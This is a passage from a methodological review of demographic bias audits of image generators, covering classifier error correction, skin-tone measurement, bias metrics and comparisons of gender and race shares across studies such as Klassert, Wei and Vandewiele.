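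2. Generate about 200 images per group with every model, using the audit's settings. If the classifier is right 95% of the time, this gives a margin of error of about 3 points.
3. Calculate F and M separately for each model.
4. Correct each model's measured share with its own F and M, and check whether the gap remains.

The correction rearranges the first formula:

p = (measured share − (1 − M)) / (F + M − 1)

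For model B, the corrected share is (0.405 − 0.01) / 0.79, or 50%. For Teo and colleagues' Stable Diffusion prompt, it is 18.3% using the rounded figures, and they report 18.7%. Both are much closer to the hand count than CLIP's 20.3%. The corrected share's margin of error has to be wider because F and M are also uncertain.

Calculating the errors separately for each model matters. Wei and colleagues published error tables for generated faces that pooled the four Western models in one group and the four Chinese models in another, so the averages could hide a problem with one model's faces.

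A group named in the prompt isn't always a correct label for the image. The model may ignore the word "Latino", for example, and the mismatch is then wrongly counted as a classifier error. Women generated from prompts containing the word "female" may also be easier to recognise than women who appear unprompted, if the word leads to longer hair or more make-up. Hand-labelling a sample of ordinary audit images from each model is therefore worthwhile, and the sample should include plenty that the classifier labelled as the rarer gender.

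### Measuring skin tone

Race labels can miss differences in skin tone. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (Balestri, 2026) compared Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image with OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5. DeepFace labelled about 96% of the faces from each system as white. But on the prompt "a person", the average skin tone was 5.1 for Gemini and 3.5 for GPT on the Monk scale, which has ten steps from light to dark.

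Sociologist Ellis Monk designed that scale to cover the range of skin tones around the world. The older Fitzpatrick scale has six types and describes how skin reacts to the sun. It came from work with mostly white populations and distinguishes darker tones poorly. The Fitzpatrick types are ordered but not evenly spaced, so Balestri reports the number of images in each type instead of an average.

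The colour of a face in a picture also depends on the lighting. Balestri's software tries to remove that effect before it measures the skin:

1. It converts the image to CIELAB, a colour space that separates lightness from colour. It evens out local contrast in the lightness and blends the result equally with the original.
2. It treats the brightest background pixels as white and shifts the colours of the whole image to match. Leaving the face out of this step keeps the software from "correcting" warm skin towards grey.
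3. It outlines the face with 468 landmarks, cuts out the eyes, eyebrows, nostrils and mouth, and extends the area up the forehead.
4. It sorts the remaining pixels into four colour clusters and averages the largest ones, adding clusters until they cover at least 36% of the skin. This limits the influence of glare and shadow.
5. It assigns the average colour to the nearest swatch on the Monk scale, the Fitzpatrick scale and a third scale called PERLA.

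Balestri describes two ways to measure which swatch is nearest. One is the simplest distance between two CIELAB colours, √(ΔL² + Δa² + Δb²), where L is lightness, a runs from green to red and b from blue to yellow. The other, described in a different passage, is a more elaborate formula called CIEDE2000. The choice could change which swatch a face is assigned to if its colour lies near the border between two.

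The paper gives no error rate for its skin-tone labels, only a visual check that most images looked more evenly lit. The second step could go wrong if the brightest part of the background is a yellow wall or an orange sky. Make-up is a more serious problem for this comparison. Women in the images often wore blush and contouring, which made their measured skin tone darker, and Gemini showed mostly women while GPT showed mostly men. Make-up may therefore explain some of the gap between the two systems. Comparing the systems separately for women and men would reduce this problem.

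A simple test would be to add known colour casts to a few hundred of the images and see how much the measured skin tone changes. Balestri cites experiments in which lighting, camera and background shifted apparent skin tone by more than one Monk step, so an average gap of half a step between two models would be weak evidence of a real difference.

### Simple scores for gender

*Newer Is Not Fairer* uses two scores that are easy to calculate by hand:

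distance from equal shares = |percentage of men − 50|

gap from workforce = percentage of women in the images − percentage of women in the occupation

The choice of baseline can change which model looks less biased. In the US figures that Gupta and Brown use, 87% of registered nurses are women. If one model showed women in 65% of its nurse images and another showed only women, the first would be closer to equal shares (15 points away, compared with 50), but the second would be closer to the workforce figure (13 points above it, compared with 22 below).

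For the model that shows only women to rank as less biased, the workforce figure must be above 82.5%, the midpoint between the two models. The ranking could therefore differ between countries, even for the same images.

Both scores can mislead when an auditor averages them over occupations. Distance from equal shares ignores direction, so it is the same for a model that shows 70% men in every occupation and one that shows 70% women. Workforce gaps keep their sign, so they can cancel out. A model that is 10 points too high on nurses and 10 points too low on engineers has an average gap of zero. Auditors can avoid this problem by publishing the average size of the gaps next to the signed average.

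Mean absolute deviation (MAD) extends the distance from equal shares to any number of groups. For k groups it is

MAD = (|p₁ − 1/k| + … + |pₖ − 1/k|) / k

and the auditor then averages it over occupations. With two genders, a 65% share gives 0.15. With four racial groups at 70%, 10%, 10% and 10%, MAD is 0.225. The maximum is 0.5 for two groups and 0.375 for four, so nobody should compare a gender MAD directly with a race MAD.

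MAD also rises when there are few images. Four images from a perfectly balanced model split two and two in 6 cases out of 16, three and one in 8, and four and none in 2, which gives an average MAD of 0.1875. Klassert, Ulges and Fu (2026), in *BAFIS*, generated four images per prompt for 151 occupations and report a gender MAD of 0.195 for their best model, DALL-E 3. They note that no model reaches their "random" baseline, but that baseline is about 0.08, roughly what a balanced model would get from 25 images per occupation. To the extent that their scores were calculated from sets of four images, a balanced model would have missed the baseline too.

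### Choosing a reference population

Equal shares are the simplest reference, and Teo and colleagues note that most work on fair image generators uses them. They need no labour statistics and stay the same from country to country. The moral argument for them is that if pictures influence who people imagine as an engineer, a model that copies an unequal workforce helps to keep it unequal. The main objection is that images matching the actual gender balance in nursing would be scored as biased. For race, equal shares also depend on how many groups are used, since each group's share is 25% with four groups and about 14% with seven.

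Comparing images with workforce figures instead tests whether a model exaggerates existing differences. This suits uses such as a careers website, where readers may take the pictures as information about the world. But it makes today's workforce the target, and the figures are often hard to match to a prompt. Gupta and Brown found that "cleaner" could mean US janitors, 29% of whom are women, or housekeeping cleaners, 89% of whom are, so they used a weighted average of 46%. "Scientist" covers both physicists, about 20% of whom are women, and psychologists, about 75% of whom are.

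Other studies had similar trouble. Klassert and colleagues had to match their 151 occupations roughly to broad sectors in German employment statistics. Contreras asked four language models to look up US and global figures and took the median for each occupation. The models usually gave similar answers, but that doesn't mean the answers were right.

The argument for using the world population as the baseline for a prompt such as "a person" is that people all over the world use these models. The United Nations publishes figures for gender and age but not for race, so Wei and colleagues mostly assigned whole countries or regions to one racial group. They also compared the Western models with US and European populations, and the Chinese models with China's. This hardly changed the findings on gender and age, but it made some Western models' large share of white faces look much less excessive.

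Bias can also be measured against public expectations. Klassert and colleagues asked website visitors to compare pairs of models on bias. DALL-E 3, which came closest to equal shares, also ranked first overall. Midjourney v6.1 ranked slightly higher in the English-language votes, but that lead could easily be chance because there were only 251 comparisons.

For most audits, the best approach is probably to choose one main reference in advance, explain why, and publish the raw shares so that readers can apply another reference.

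### Scores for whole distributions

Race and age each have several groups, and these groups rarely have equal shares of the reference population. Wei and colleagues use three scores to handle this. In the formulas below, p is a group's share of the images, q is its share of the reference population, and the sum runs over all groups.

Total variation distance (TVD) = ½ × sum of |p − q|

This is the fraction of images that would have to change group to match the reference.

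Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence = sum of q × ln(q / p)

KL gives heavy weight to groups that are common in the reference but rare in the images. If a group is missing from the images, p is 0 and the score is infinite. Swapping p and q gives a different result.

Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence = ½ × KL from q to h + ½ × KL from p to h, where h = (p + q) / 2

Because h lies halfway between the two distributions, JS stays finite and doesn't depend on which comes first.

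The nurse example shows how much the choice can matter. All of these scores use the same US workforce figure of 87% women:

| Score | Model with 65% women | Model with only women | Closer to the workforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| TVD | 0.22 | 0.13 | Only women |
| KL, as defined above | 0.12 | infinite | 65% women |
| KL, with p and q swapped | 0.16 | 0.14 | Only women |
| JS | 0.034 | 0.047 | 65% women |

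TVD is the easiest to explain and seems the best default. KL is useful when the main concern is that a group has disappeared, but the score can then depend on the tiny number that software often substitutes for a zero share to avoid an infinite result. If a group makes up 10% of the reference and none of the images, substituting one in a million adds 1.15 to the score, while substituting one in a trillion adds 2.53.

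In Wei and colleagues' audit, how models rank on age bias depends on the metric. SANA 1.5 has the worst KL score, 13.69, compared with 8.52 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, but SANA does better on TVD, at 0.54 against 0.67. FairFace classified none of SANA's 1,000 faces as 40 or over, so the exact KL would be infinite, and the published figure must use some substitute for zero.

JS values depend on the base of the logarithm, so readers need to check the base before comparing them. The maximum is 0.69 with natural logarithms, which the table above uses, and 1 with base-2 logarithms, which make every value 1.44 times as large. Wei and colleagues' scores against the world population are consistent with natural logarithms, but their table of emotion effects includes a JS of 0.90, which is possible only in base 2. Readers would have to convert one set to compare the two or to apply the paper's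 threshold of 0.05 for a meaningful difference to both.

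## Comparing models on occupation prompts

Three studies supply much of the evidence on how models differ when the prompt names a job. Few models appear in more than one of them, and each team labelled its images differently.

| | Vandewiele and colleagues | Klassert and colleagues | *Newer Is Not Fairer* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Qwen-Image, FLUX.1-dev, Stable Diffusion XL and 3.5 Large, HiDream-I1-dev, HunyuanImage 2.1 | DALL-E 3, Midjourney v6.1, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, Playground v2.5, FLUX.1-dev | Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2.1, XL and 3 Medium |
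| Occupations | 5, all in hospitals | 151 | 20 |
| Images per prompt | 100 | 4 | 20 |
| Total images | 15,000 | 21,140 | 8,000 |
| Labels | By hand | FairFace | DeepFace |
| Languages | English | English and German | English |

A hundred images per prompt are enough to show that one model's surgeons are mostly men. Klassert and colleagues have only four images per prompt, too few to show this for any single job, but they can compare models across all 151 jobs. If images of the same job are fairly alike (ρ = 0.5 in the formula for effective sample size), each model's 604 English images for one wording give about as much information as 240 independent images, for a margin of error of about 6 percentage points.

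### Who appears in each job

Vandewiele and colleagues asked every model for an ultra-realistic photograph that was "a portrait of a surgeon", or of one of four other hospital workers. They included the word "portrait" because "a surgeon" alone often produced a group. They also tested each job with "aesthetic", "beautiful", "corporate" or "neutral" before "portrait". The table gives the share of men, averaged over the five wordings.

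| Job | Qwen-Image | HunyuanImage 2.1 | HiDream-I1-dev | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | Stable Diffusion XL | FLUX.1-dev |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon | 100% | 100% | 100% | 92% | 97% | 23% |
| Cardiologist | 100% | 93% | 94% | 92% | 93% | 73% |
| Hospital director | 100% | 85% | 43% | 85% | 82% | 17% |
| Paramedic | 93% | 100% | 93% | 67% | 63% | 9% |
| Nurse | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

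All 3,000 pictures of nurses showed women. About 13% of registered nurses in the US are men, so models that matched that workforce would have produced about 390 pictures of men.

On the other jobs, FLUX.1-dev differs from the other models. With no adjective in the prompt, it showed men in 17% of its surgeon portraits. Vandewiele and colleagues cite 17% as the share of women among UK surgeons, so FLUX.1-dev roughly reversed that workforce's gender ratio. Qwen-Image came much closer to the real figure, but it never showed a female surgeon in 500 attempts.

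The researchers labelled the images themselves and replaced 68 that showed both a man and a woman, or nobody. They don't report hiding the model names during labelling, but this probably mattered little because the pictures were so strongly gendered. A bigger limitation is that four of the six models ran in a compressed 8-bit form, and Qwen-Image used 20 steps instead of the 50 in Dai and colleagues' benchmark. The published numbers also contain small errors, such as a set of 100 paramedics from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large listed as 94 men and 16 women.

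FLUX.1-dev looks less unusual over a wider range of jobs. Klassert and colleagues used prompts such as "A photo of the face of an accountant" for all 151 occupations. With English prompts, about 70% of Playground v2.5's faces were male, and Midjourney v6.1 and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium also produced more male than female faces. FLUX.1-dev and DALL-E 3 produced close to equal shares of each.

Even when images show equal numbers of women and men overall, the shares can differ widely between jobs. Across the five models, women made up 72% of the faces for healthcare and social services, but 26% for technical jobs and 14% for construction and maintenance.

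A much larger study, *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025), found the same division of jobs by gender. It tested 575 occupations from US labour statistics on five open-weight models from the FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3 families. The researchers generated 200 images per occupation, cropped each person out of the background and used a vision-language model to label the person's gender. The labelling model made one error on 229 photographs of real people. Women appeared in about 96% of the images for nursing jobs, 1% of those for construction jobs and almost none of those for installers. Ranking the jobs by their share of women gave very similar results for all five models.

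### How wording changes the shares

The hospital study allows a direct test of the effect of adjectives because the rest of the prompt stayed the same. Across the 24 combinations of model and job, excluding nurses, adding "beautiful" lowered the share of men in 18 and left it unchanged in six. The average share fell from 85% to 63%.

The effect of "corporate" is less consistent. Compared with no adjective, it raises the average share of men only from 85% to 86%. FLUX.1-dev showed many more men, with their share rising from 17% to 67% among surgeons and from 4% to 37% among paramedics. But Stable Diffusion XL showed fewer men in all four jobs, and HiDream's share of male hospital directors fell from 72% to 25%. Vandewiele and colleagues conclude that "corporate" reinforces male depictions, which is true when the comparison is with "beautiful".

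Adding one adjective to a prompt can reverse which of two models shows more men. With no adjective, 72% of HiDream's images of hospital directors showed men, compared with 20% of FLUX.1-dev's. With "corporate" added, the figures were 25% and 41%. Sampling error is unlikely to explain either gap, since even the smaller one, 16 points, exceeds its margin of error of about 13 points.

Adjectives also affect the gender of the people shown when the prompt names no job. *Gender bias in text-to-image generative artificial intelligence* (Weinmann, Messingschlager and Appel, 2026) compared DALL-E 3, Midjourney v6.1 and Stable Diffusion XL. Across the three models combined, "a competent person" produced fewer women than men, while "a warm person" produced more women.

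Auditors can also describe a job instead of naming it. Klassert and colleagues replaced "an accountant" with "a person who manages finances for others as a profession". They combined these prompts with requests for groups of workers and found a lower gender MAD than for job titles, on every model and in both languages.

This comparison probably exaggerates the benefit. A group picture contains several faces, and MAD tends to fall as the number of faces rises, even if the model's default stays the same. Reporting the descriptions and the group pictures separately would remove the problem.

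*HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026), a small test on Midjourney, avoids this problem by counting men directly. It used 67 occupations and generated one image from each job title and one from a description of the role. The share of men was 82.1% with the title and 65.7% with the description. With only 67 images of each kind, that 16-point gap has a margin of error of about 15 points if the images are treated as independent. The direction agrees with Klassert and colleagues' result, but the size of the effect remains uncertain.

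*Newer Is Not Fairer* reports that Stable Diffusion has become more sensitive to prompt wording over successive versions. The standard deviation of the male share across five templates rose from 9.6 points in version 1.5 to 13.3 in 3 Medium. However, each template had only 20 images per job. If a model showed men and women equally often for a job, chance alone would give a standard deviation of about 11 points between independent samples of that size. Chance has less effect when nearly every image shows a man, so a model can look more sensitive because some of its jobs have become more balanced. More images per template would show how much of the increase comes from wording.

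### German prompts and race

Klassert and colleagues also measured how translating the prompts into German changed the faces. FairFace classified every face as white, Black, Asian or Indian.

| Model | White faces, English prompts | White faces, German prompts | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playground v2.5 | 91% | 88% | −3 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 87% | 94% | +7 |
| Midjourney v6.1 | 70% | 81% | +12 |
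| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 68% | 97% | +29 |
| DALL-E 3 | 43% | 46% | +3 |

The prompt language changes the models' ranking as well as the percentages. With English prompts, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium had a slightly smaller share of white faces than Midjourney. With German prompts, it had the largest share of all five models, and the other three groups together made up just over 3% of its faces.

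The rise in white faces with German prompts has at least two possible explanations. German wording may steer a model toward people who look German, or the model may process German less accurately and fall back on a more general default. The study wasn't designed to distinguish these, but adding "in Germany" to the English prompts would be a simple test. A similar rise in white faces would make the implied location a plausible explanation.

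DALL-E 3 changed little, perhaps because the hosted system rewrites German prompts in English before it generates the picture.

FairFace sorted faces into four racial groups, with no separate category for Latino or Middle Eastern faces, so some faces counted as white or Indian might belong elsewhere under a longer list. This makes the exact shares uncertain, but labelling problems are unlikely to explain Stable Diffusion's 29-point rise when only the prompt language changed.

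The German results for gender are harder to interpret. Playground and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium showed more than 80% men on the plain job titles, which is unsurprising because titles such as "Buchhalter" (accountant) are grammatically masculine. But when results from the five models are pooled, German prompts seem to reduce the male skew in several sectors. In construction and maintenance, for example, women made up 14% of the faces generated from English prompts and 30% of those from German prompts.

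The German set may have caused this difference, because it includes feminine titles such as "Buchhalterin", which refer specifically to women. Klassert and colleagues left these prompts out of their MAD scores but don't say whether they did the same for the sector percentages. If feminine titles made up a quarter of the German images and always produced women, only 6% of the remaining images would need to show women to give the 30% total. That 6% is less than half the English figure. Without sector results that exclude feminine titles, the percentages aren't evidence that German makes the models more balanced.

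### Why users' votes only partly matched the statistics

Klassert and colleagues showed visitors to their website up to four pictures from each of two models for the same prompt. The visitors voted separately on bias, image quality and how well the pictures matched the prompt. The researchers turned 459 of these comparisons into Elo ratings, which are used in chess. The larger the gap between two ratings, the more often the higher-rated side is expected to win.

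On bias in English, the ratings ran from 1061 for Midjourney to 902 for Playground. By the standard Elo formula, Midjourney should win 71% of its comparisons with Playground but only 52% of those with DALL-E 3, which scored 1050. The top two are practically tied, even though DALL-E 3 was clearly closer to equal shares on both gender and race.

Klassert and colleagues define bias in the vote relative to existing social expectations, whereas MAD measures how far the images are from equal shares. A voter who expects nurses to be women may see four female nurses as normal, but they would get the worst possible MAD score.

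With only four pictures per model, a vote also depends heavily on chance. Hundreds of votes on each pair of models would average this out, but the 251 English comparisons amount to only about 25 per pair.

Race may have influenced the votes more than gender did. FLUX.1-dev showed nearly equal numbers of men and women for English job titles, yet users ranked it fourth of five on bias. FLUX.1-dev and last-place Playground had the largest shares of white faces. In German, DALL-E 3 led the next model by nearly 200 points and was the only model with fewer than 80% white faces. Five models are too few to establish this explanation, but asking users to vote separately on gender and race would test it.

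Users seem to have judged bias separately from image quality when they voted. FLUX.1-dev ranked first for image quality but near the bottom on bias, while DALL-E 3 ranked last for quality and first overall on bias.

### Whether Stable Diffusion XL is the most skewed version

In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown conclude that Stable Diffusion XL is the most gender-biased of the four generations they tested. XL remains widely used even though a less skewed successor exists, which they call a "deployment gap".

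| Measure | 1.5 | 2.1 | XL | 3 Medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of men | 77.0% | 77.3% | 81.0% | 70.1% |
| Average distance from equal shares | 28.9 points | 31.5 points | 32.5 points | 29.1 points |
| Women compared with the US workforce | −27.1 points | −27.6 points | −31.2 points | −20.4 points |
| White faces | 56.7% | 57.1% | 60.7% | 62.0% |

XL does worst on all three gender measures. However, 3 Medium is no closer to equal shares than 1.5, even though it shows fewer men overall. It improves mainly in the ten jobs classified as historically female, such as teacher and social worker, where 45.2% of its images showed men, compared with 65.5% for XL. It barely improves in the ten jobs classified as historically male, where the figures work out at 95.0% and 96.5%. The share of pilots shown as men rose from 80–88% in earlier versions to 98% in 3 Medium.

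The main problem is that the study generated images at 512 × 512 pixels. That size is standard for 1.5 and the version of 2.1 the study used, but XL and 3 Medium normally generate images at 1024 × 1024. The 4-point difference between 1.5 and XL could therefore come partly from running XL at an unsuitable size. XL also takes the image size as an input alongside the prompt, because its developers trained it on images of many sizes. Requesting 512 pixels may make it produce images like its smaller training images, which could show different people from the larger ones.

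Image size is a weaker explanation for the 11-point difference between XL and 3 Medium, since both models generated images below their normal size. The reduction may still have affected them differently.

The hospital study ran XL at 1024 pixels and found no such excess. Averaged over the four jobs other than nurse, men made up 83% of XL's images and 84% of those from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. This counts against treating XL's stronger skew as a general fact about the model, though it isn't a direct replication, because the study compared XL with 3.5 Large rather than 3 Medium and used different jobs and prompts.

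There is also reason to doubt the labels. Gupta and Brown report men in 40% of XL's nurse images and 42% of 3 Medium's. Vandewiele and colleagues found none in 500 nurse images from XL. Girrbach and colleagues tested five models, including 3 Medium, and found an average of 96% women in nursing jobs. Even if the other four models produced only women, 3 Medium's share of men could hardly have been above 20%.

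DeepFace may have mislabelled many female nurses as men. If nearly all of XL's nurses were really women, DeepFace mislabelled roughly 40% of them. But if it had made errors at that rate for women in every job, about 8 of the 50 images in the random check should have had the wrong label, and only 2 did. The different prompts and image size may therefore have produced some actual male nurses as well.

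Even a smaller labelling problem could affect the ranking. If women really appear in 40% of the images from both 1.5 and XL, recognising women 10 percentage points less often in XL's images would produce the 4-point difference.

To resolve this, someone could run XL on the same 100 prompts at both sizes, with 20 images per prompt at each size (4,000 in total), and have people label a sample from each set. For now, the evidence shows only that XL had the highest measured share of men when all four models ran at 512 pixels and DeepFace labelled the results.

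### How models respond to a request for diversity

Users can ask a model for something other than its default, but the same request has very different effects on different models. In *Prompting Away Stereotypes?*, Raza, Powers and colleagues (2025) tested five models on five jobs, comparing a plain prompt, such as "A CEO in an office", with one that also asked for diversity in gender and ethnicity "across the batch".

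| Model | Women as CEOs, plain prompt | Women as CEOs, diversity prompt | Women as software engineers, plain prompt | Women as software engineers, diversity prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-2 Image | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Imagen 4 | 50% | 90% | 0% | 90% |
| Stable Diffusion XL Turbo | 0% | 60% | 0% | 30% |
| DALL-E 3 | 70% | 100% | 60% | 100% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 56% | 33% | 0% | 43% |

xAI's Grok-2 went from one extreme to the other. Stable Diffusion XL Turbo, a faster variant of Stable Diffusion XL, did much the same for race. With the diversity prompt, it depicted every nurse and software engineer as Black and every teacher as Asian.

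The wording of the request may help explain this. The example code that Raza and colleagues published requests one picture at a time from DALL-E 3. The model therefore has no record of the other pictures in the batch and can't balance them. If it responds to "diversity" by showing a woman, it will do so every time. Choosing the gender at random before each request and naming it in the prompt would produce a mixed set more reliably.

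Each condition has at most ten images, so only the largest changes are convincing. If all ten images show men, the true share of women could plausibly be as high as 31%, and if all ten show women, it could be as low as 69%. Grok-2's reversal is therefore clear, but FLUX.1-dev's fall from 56% to 33% is not, particularly because those percentages imply fewer than ten usable images.

The results from the plain prompts also add to the doubts about *Newer Is Not Fairer*. All ten teachers from XL Turbo were women, whereas Gupta and Brown reported that XL showed men in more than three quarters of its teacher images. XL Turbo and XL are different but closely related models, and Raza's team labelled its images by hand.

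### Audits of newer models

There is less evidence on the newest models, because the audits that include them were mostly designed to answer other questions. *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (Alvero, Dennison and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 systems, including FLUX.2, GPT Image 2, Nano Banana 2, Nano Banana Pro and Midjourney v8. The prompts covered eight jobs, such as doctor, nurse, construction worker and retail worker. But the prompts in the main comparisons specified the person's sex and ethnic group, because the study aimed to measure how attractive the faces looked.

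This design could also show whom each system depicts when the prompt doesn't specify sex or ethnic group. The full set of 51,300 images includes, for each system, 1,120 from prompts with all the terms specified and about 780 from prompts that omitted the sex, the ethnic group or the job. Labelling the people in the images without a stated sex or ethnic group would give a first comparison of these defaults across all 27 systems. With only a few images per job, though, the comparison would be more useful for overall shares than for individual occupations.

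When automatic labels are used to compare versions of a model, a trend may reflect how well the labeling software handles newer images. In the software's attractiveness scores, the gap between generated faces and real photographs nearly halved from GPT Image 1.5 to GPT Image 2, but in human ratings on a scale from 1 to 7, it fell only from 2.06 points to 1.81. For Midjourney, the gap shrank from v6 to v8 in the software's scores but grew in the human ratings.

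Four other audits cover part of the question, but none provides a table of default gender and race by job for the current OpenAI and Google models alongside FLUX.2. Balestri tested GPT Image 1.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, but only with prompts such as "a person". Kim and colleagues used occupation prompts on FLUX.2 and found that the gender shares changed with guidance. Dai and colleagues included GPT Image 2 and Nano Banana 2, but scored how closely pictures fitted a stereotype. Gupta and Brown ran a small test of GPT-image-1, an older release.

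A new audit could reuse the 151 job titles from Klassert and colleagues. Testing three systems with ten images per title would require 4,530 images. Keeping the original prompts would make the results comparable with those for DALL-E 3 and FLUX.1-dev.

### What replicates across studies

The most consistent finding is that the models divide jobs by gender. In nearly every comparison, they show construction and technical workers as mostly men and nurses as mostly women. *Newer Is Not Fairer* finds a much smaller female majority among nurses. The three exceptions for nurses all come from Raza and colleagues' small samples. DALL-E 3 showed women in only 30% of its nurse images with the plain prompt and 29% with the diversity prompt, and Imagen 4 showed them in 40% with the diversity prompt.

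White majorities are also common. Gupta and Brown report that 62% of the faces from Stable Diffusion 3 Medium are white, and Klassert and colleagues report 68%, even though the two studies used different classifiers, occupations and racial categories.

DALL-E 3's results for race do not replicate. In Klassert and colleagues' images from English prompts, 17% of DALL-E 3's faces were Asian and 23% were Indian. In the images from Raza and colleagues' plain prompts, an average of 84% of people across five jobs were Asian, and all the nurses were. Different jobs and labels, changes to the hosted system, or the way it rewrote the prompts could explain some of this difference. A claim about DALL-E 3's racial default should therefore include a date and, if possible, the rewritten prompts.

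The studies also seem to disagree about whether models exaggerate imbalances in the real workforce. Gupta and Brown found far fewer women in the generated images than in US statistics, while Klassert and colleagues found no general exaggeration compared with German statistics. But Klassert and colleagues compared whole sectors, where opposite errors on individual jobs can cancel out.

Comparing individual jobs avoids this problem. Girrbach and colleagues had US figures for 365 occupations. Depending on the model, the images exaggerated the male majority in 79% to 88% of mostly male jobs and the female majority in 41% to 63% of mostly female jobs. The evidence that these five models exaggerate majorities is therefore strong for male majorities but mixed for female ones.

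FLUX.1-dev is the clearest case of a model whose apparent default depends on the study:

| Study | Typical prompt | Image size | Result for FLUX.1-dev |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vandewiele and colleagues | "a portrait of a surgeon" | 1024 × 1024 | 76% women over all five jobs |
| Klassert and colleagues | "A photo of the face of an accountant" | Default | Close to equal shares |
| Raza and colleagues | "A CEO in an office" | 1024 × 1024 | From no women among software engineers to only women among nurses |
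| Girrbach and colleagues | "a person working as" an accountant | 512 × 512 | Mostly men in most jobs |

The choice of jobs must account for some of the variation, since a study of hospital jobs includes no construction workers. The word "portrait" may also produce more images of women, and image size may matter because Girrbach and colleagues ran FLUX.1-dev at half the width and height they used for the other models. An auditor could separate the effects of wording and size by generating images of surgeons with both "a portrait of a surgeon" and "a person working as a surgeon", each at both sizes. With 100 images in each of the four conditions, differences of about 20 percentage points or more should be clear.

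## Comparing models on prompts for an unspecified person

Job titles have associations with gender, race and age that can hide a model's general default. In the hospital study, all of Qwen-Image's surgeons were men and all of its nurses were women, so neither result shows whom it depicts when the prompt names no job. When Wei and colleagues asked for a portrait of "a person", only 13% of the faces Qwen-Image generated were women's. Prompts that don't specify the person also resemble many ordinary requests, such as "a person walking a dog".

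A prompt for an unspecified person has no obvious reference population, so *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (2026) adds a detail for which the US census publishes racial shares, as in "A person from Baltimore" or "a person with the last name Charles". Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo was consistently furthest from the census. For Baltimore, Google's Imagen 4 Fast showed far more white people than the other models did. All the models came close to the census for surnames such as Schmidt, Chen and Kim, but showed too few Black people for surnames that are more common among Black Americans.

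Prompts that add a city or a surname have a clearer reference, but they measure what a model associates with that city or surname. Only the bare prompt measures what the model depicts by default.

### Eight open-weight models

Wei and colleagues ran their portrait prompt on its own and with each of six emotion words. They kept 1,000 faces per model for each prompt, or 56,000 in all. The table shows the results for the prompt without an emotion word. "Young" means under 40.

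| Model | Women | Black faces | Young faces | Young Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proteus V0.3 | 3.0% | 0.9% | 91.6% | 0% |
| Qwen-Image | 12.7% | 20.1% | 82.1% | 1.7% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 17.2% | 13.9% | 97.4% | 0.6% |
| FLUX.1-schnell | 36.0% | 8.8% | 78.5% | 1.9% |
| Kolors | 46.2% | 0.3% | 93.0% | 0% |
| Wan2.1 | 47.2% | 20.0% | 98.1% | 6.4% |
| Hunyuan-DiT | 82.2% | 0.1% | 94.9% | 0% |
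| SANA 1.5 | 95.1% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| World population | 49.7% | 16.9% | 62.7% | 5.3% if the three traits are unrelated |

With 1,000 faces per model, the margin of error is at most about 3 percentage points, so most of the differences in the share of women are far too large to be due to chance. The Qwen-Image figures come from a version with an add-on for facial detail, which may have changed who appears in the images.

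A model can do well on one trait and badly on another. Kolors showed nearly as many women as men but only 3 Black faces in 1,000. More than 80% of the faces from Kolors, Proteus and SANA were white, while about 90% of those from Hunyuan-DiT were Asian. Wan2.1 came closest to the world population on gender but was one of the two models furthest from it on age.

Older people are scarce in every model's images. FairFace classified only 41 of the 8,000 faces as 60 or over. It also classified more than 60% of SANA's faces as white girls or women aged 10 to 19. Some of these may depict adults, because the models often make teenagers and people in their twenties look almost identical.

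Wei and colleagues report in one passage that they used a fixed random seed of 1024 for all experiments, and in another that they fixed no seed. Reusing one seed for every image would have given each model 1,000 copies of the same picture, so they may have set 1024 once at the start of a run and let the software draw new noise for each image. Repeating the study should give similar shares whether or not they fixed a seed, but nobody could be sure of recreating the same pictures.

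### Why young Black women are nearly absent

Young Black women made up 1.3% of the faces on average, about a quarter of the 5.3% that Wei and colleagues expected. They calculated that expectation by multiplying the world shares of young people, women and Black people, which assumes that the three are unrelated. The true world share is probably higher, because the population of sub-Saharan Africa is younger than the world average. Without Wan2.1, the average drops to 0.6%. Wei and colleagues' table shows that Wan2.1 exceeded the expected share, although they write that no model reached it.

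In Proteus, Kolors, Hunyuan-DiT and SANA, the cause is simply a shortage of Black faces. None of the four models generated more than 9 Black faces in 1,000, so an audit of race alone would have found the problem.

The other four models showed many more Black faces, but disproportionately few of them were women. The published counts make it possible to compare the share of women among Black faces with the share among all other faces:

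| Model | Women among Black faces | Women among other faces |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-schnell | 23% | 37% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 4% | 19% |
| Qwen-Image | 9% | 14% |
| Wan2.1 | 32% | 51% |

The gap for Qwen-Image could be due to chance, but the other three gaps are too large for that. Separate audits of gender and race would miss this pattern. For example, 13.9% of the faces from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium were Black, fairly close to the world share of 16.9%, but only 6 of those 139 faces were women's.

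Wei and colleagues describe this second kind of shortfall in FLUX.1-schnell, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and Qwen-Image. Wan2.1 has it too, even though it shows the most young Black women of the models compared. They appear in 6.4% of its images, but would appear in 9.3% if gender, race and age were unrelated and its overall shares of each stayed the same.

Labelling errors could explain part of the gap if FairFace misclassifies the race of lighter-skinned Black women more often than that of Black men. People could test this by relabelling the Black, Latino and Indian faces from these four models.

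Sample size matters more for combinations of traits than for single ones. A model that matched the 5.3% would produce about five young Black women in 100 images. An audit of that size could detect their complete absence, but not whether the model produced half as many as expected.

### How emotion words change who appears

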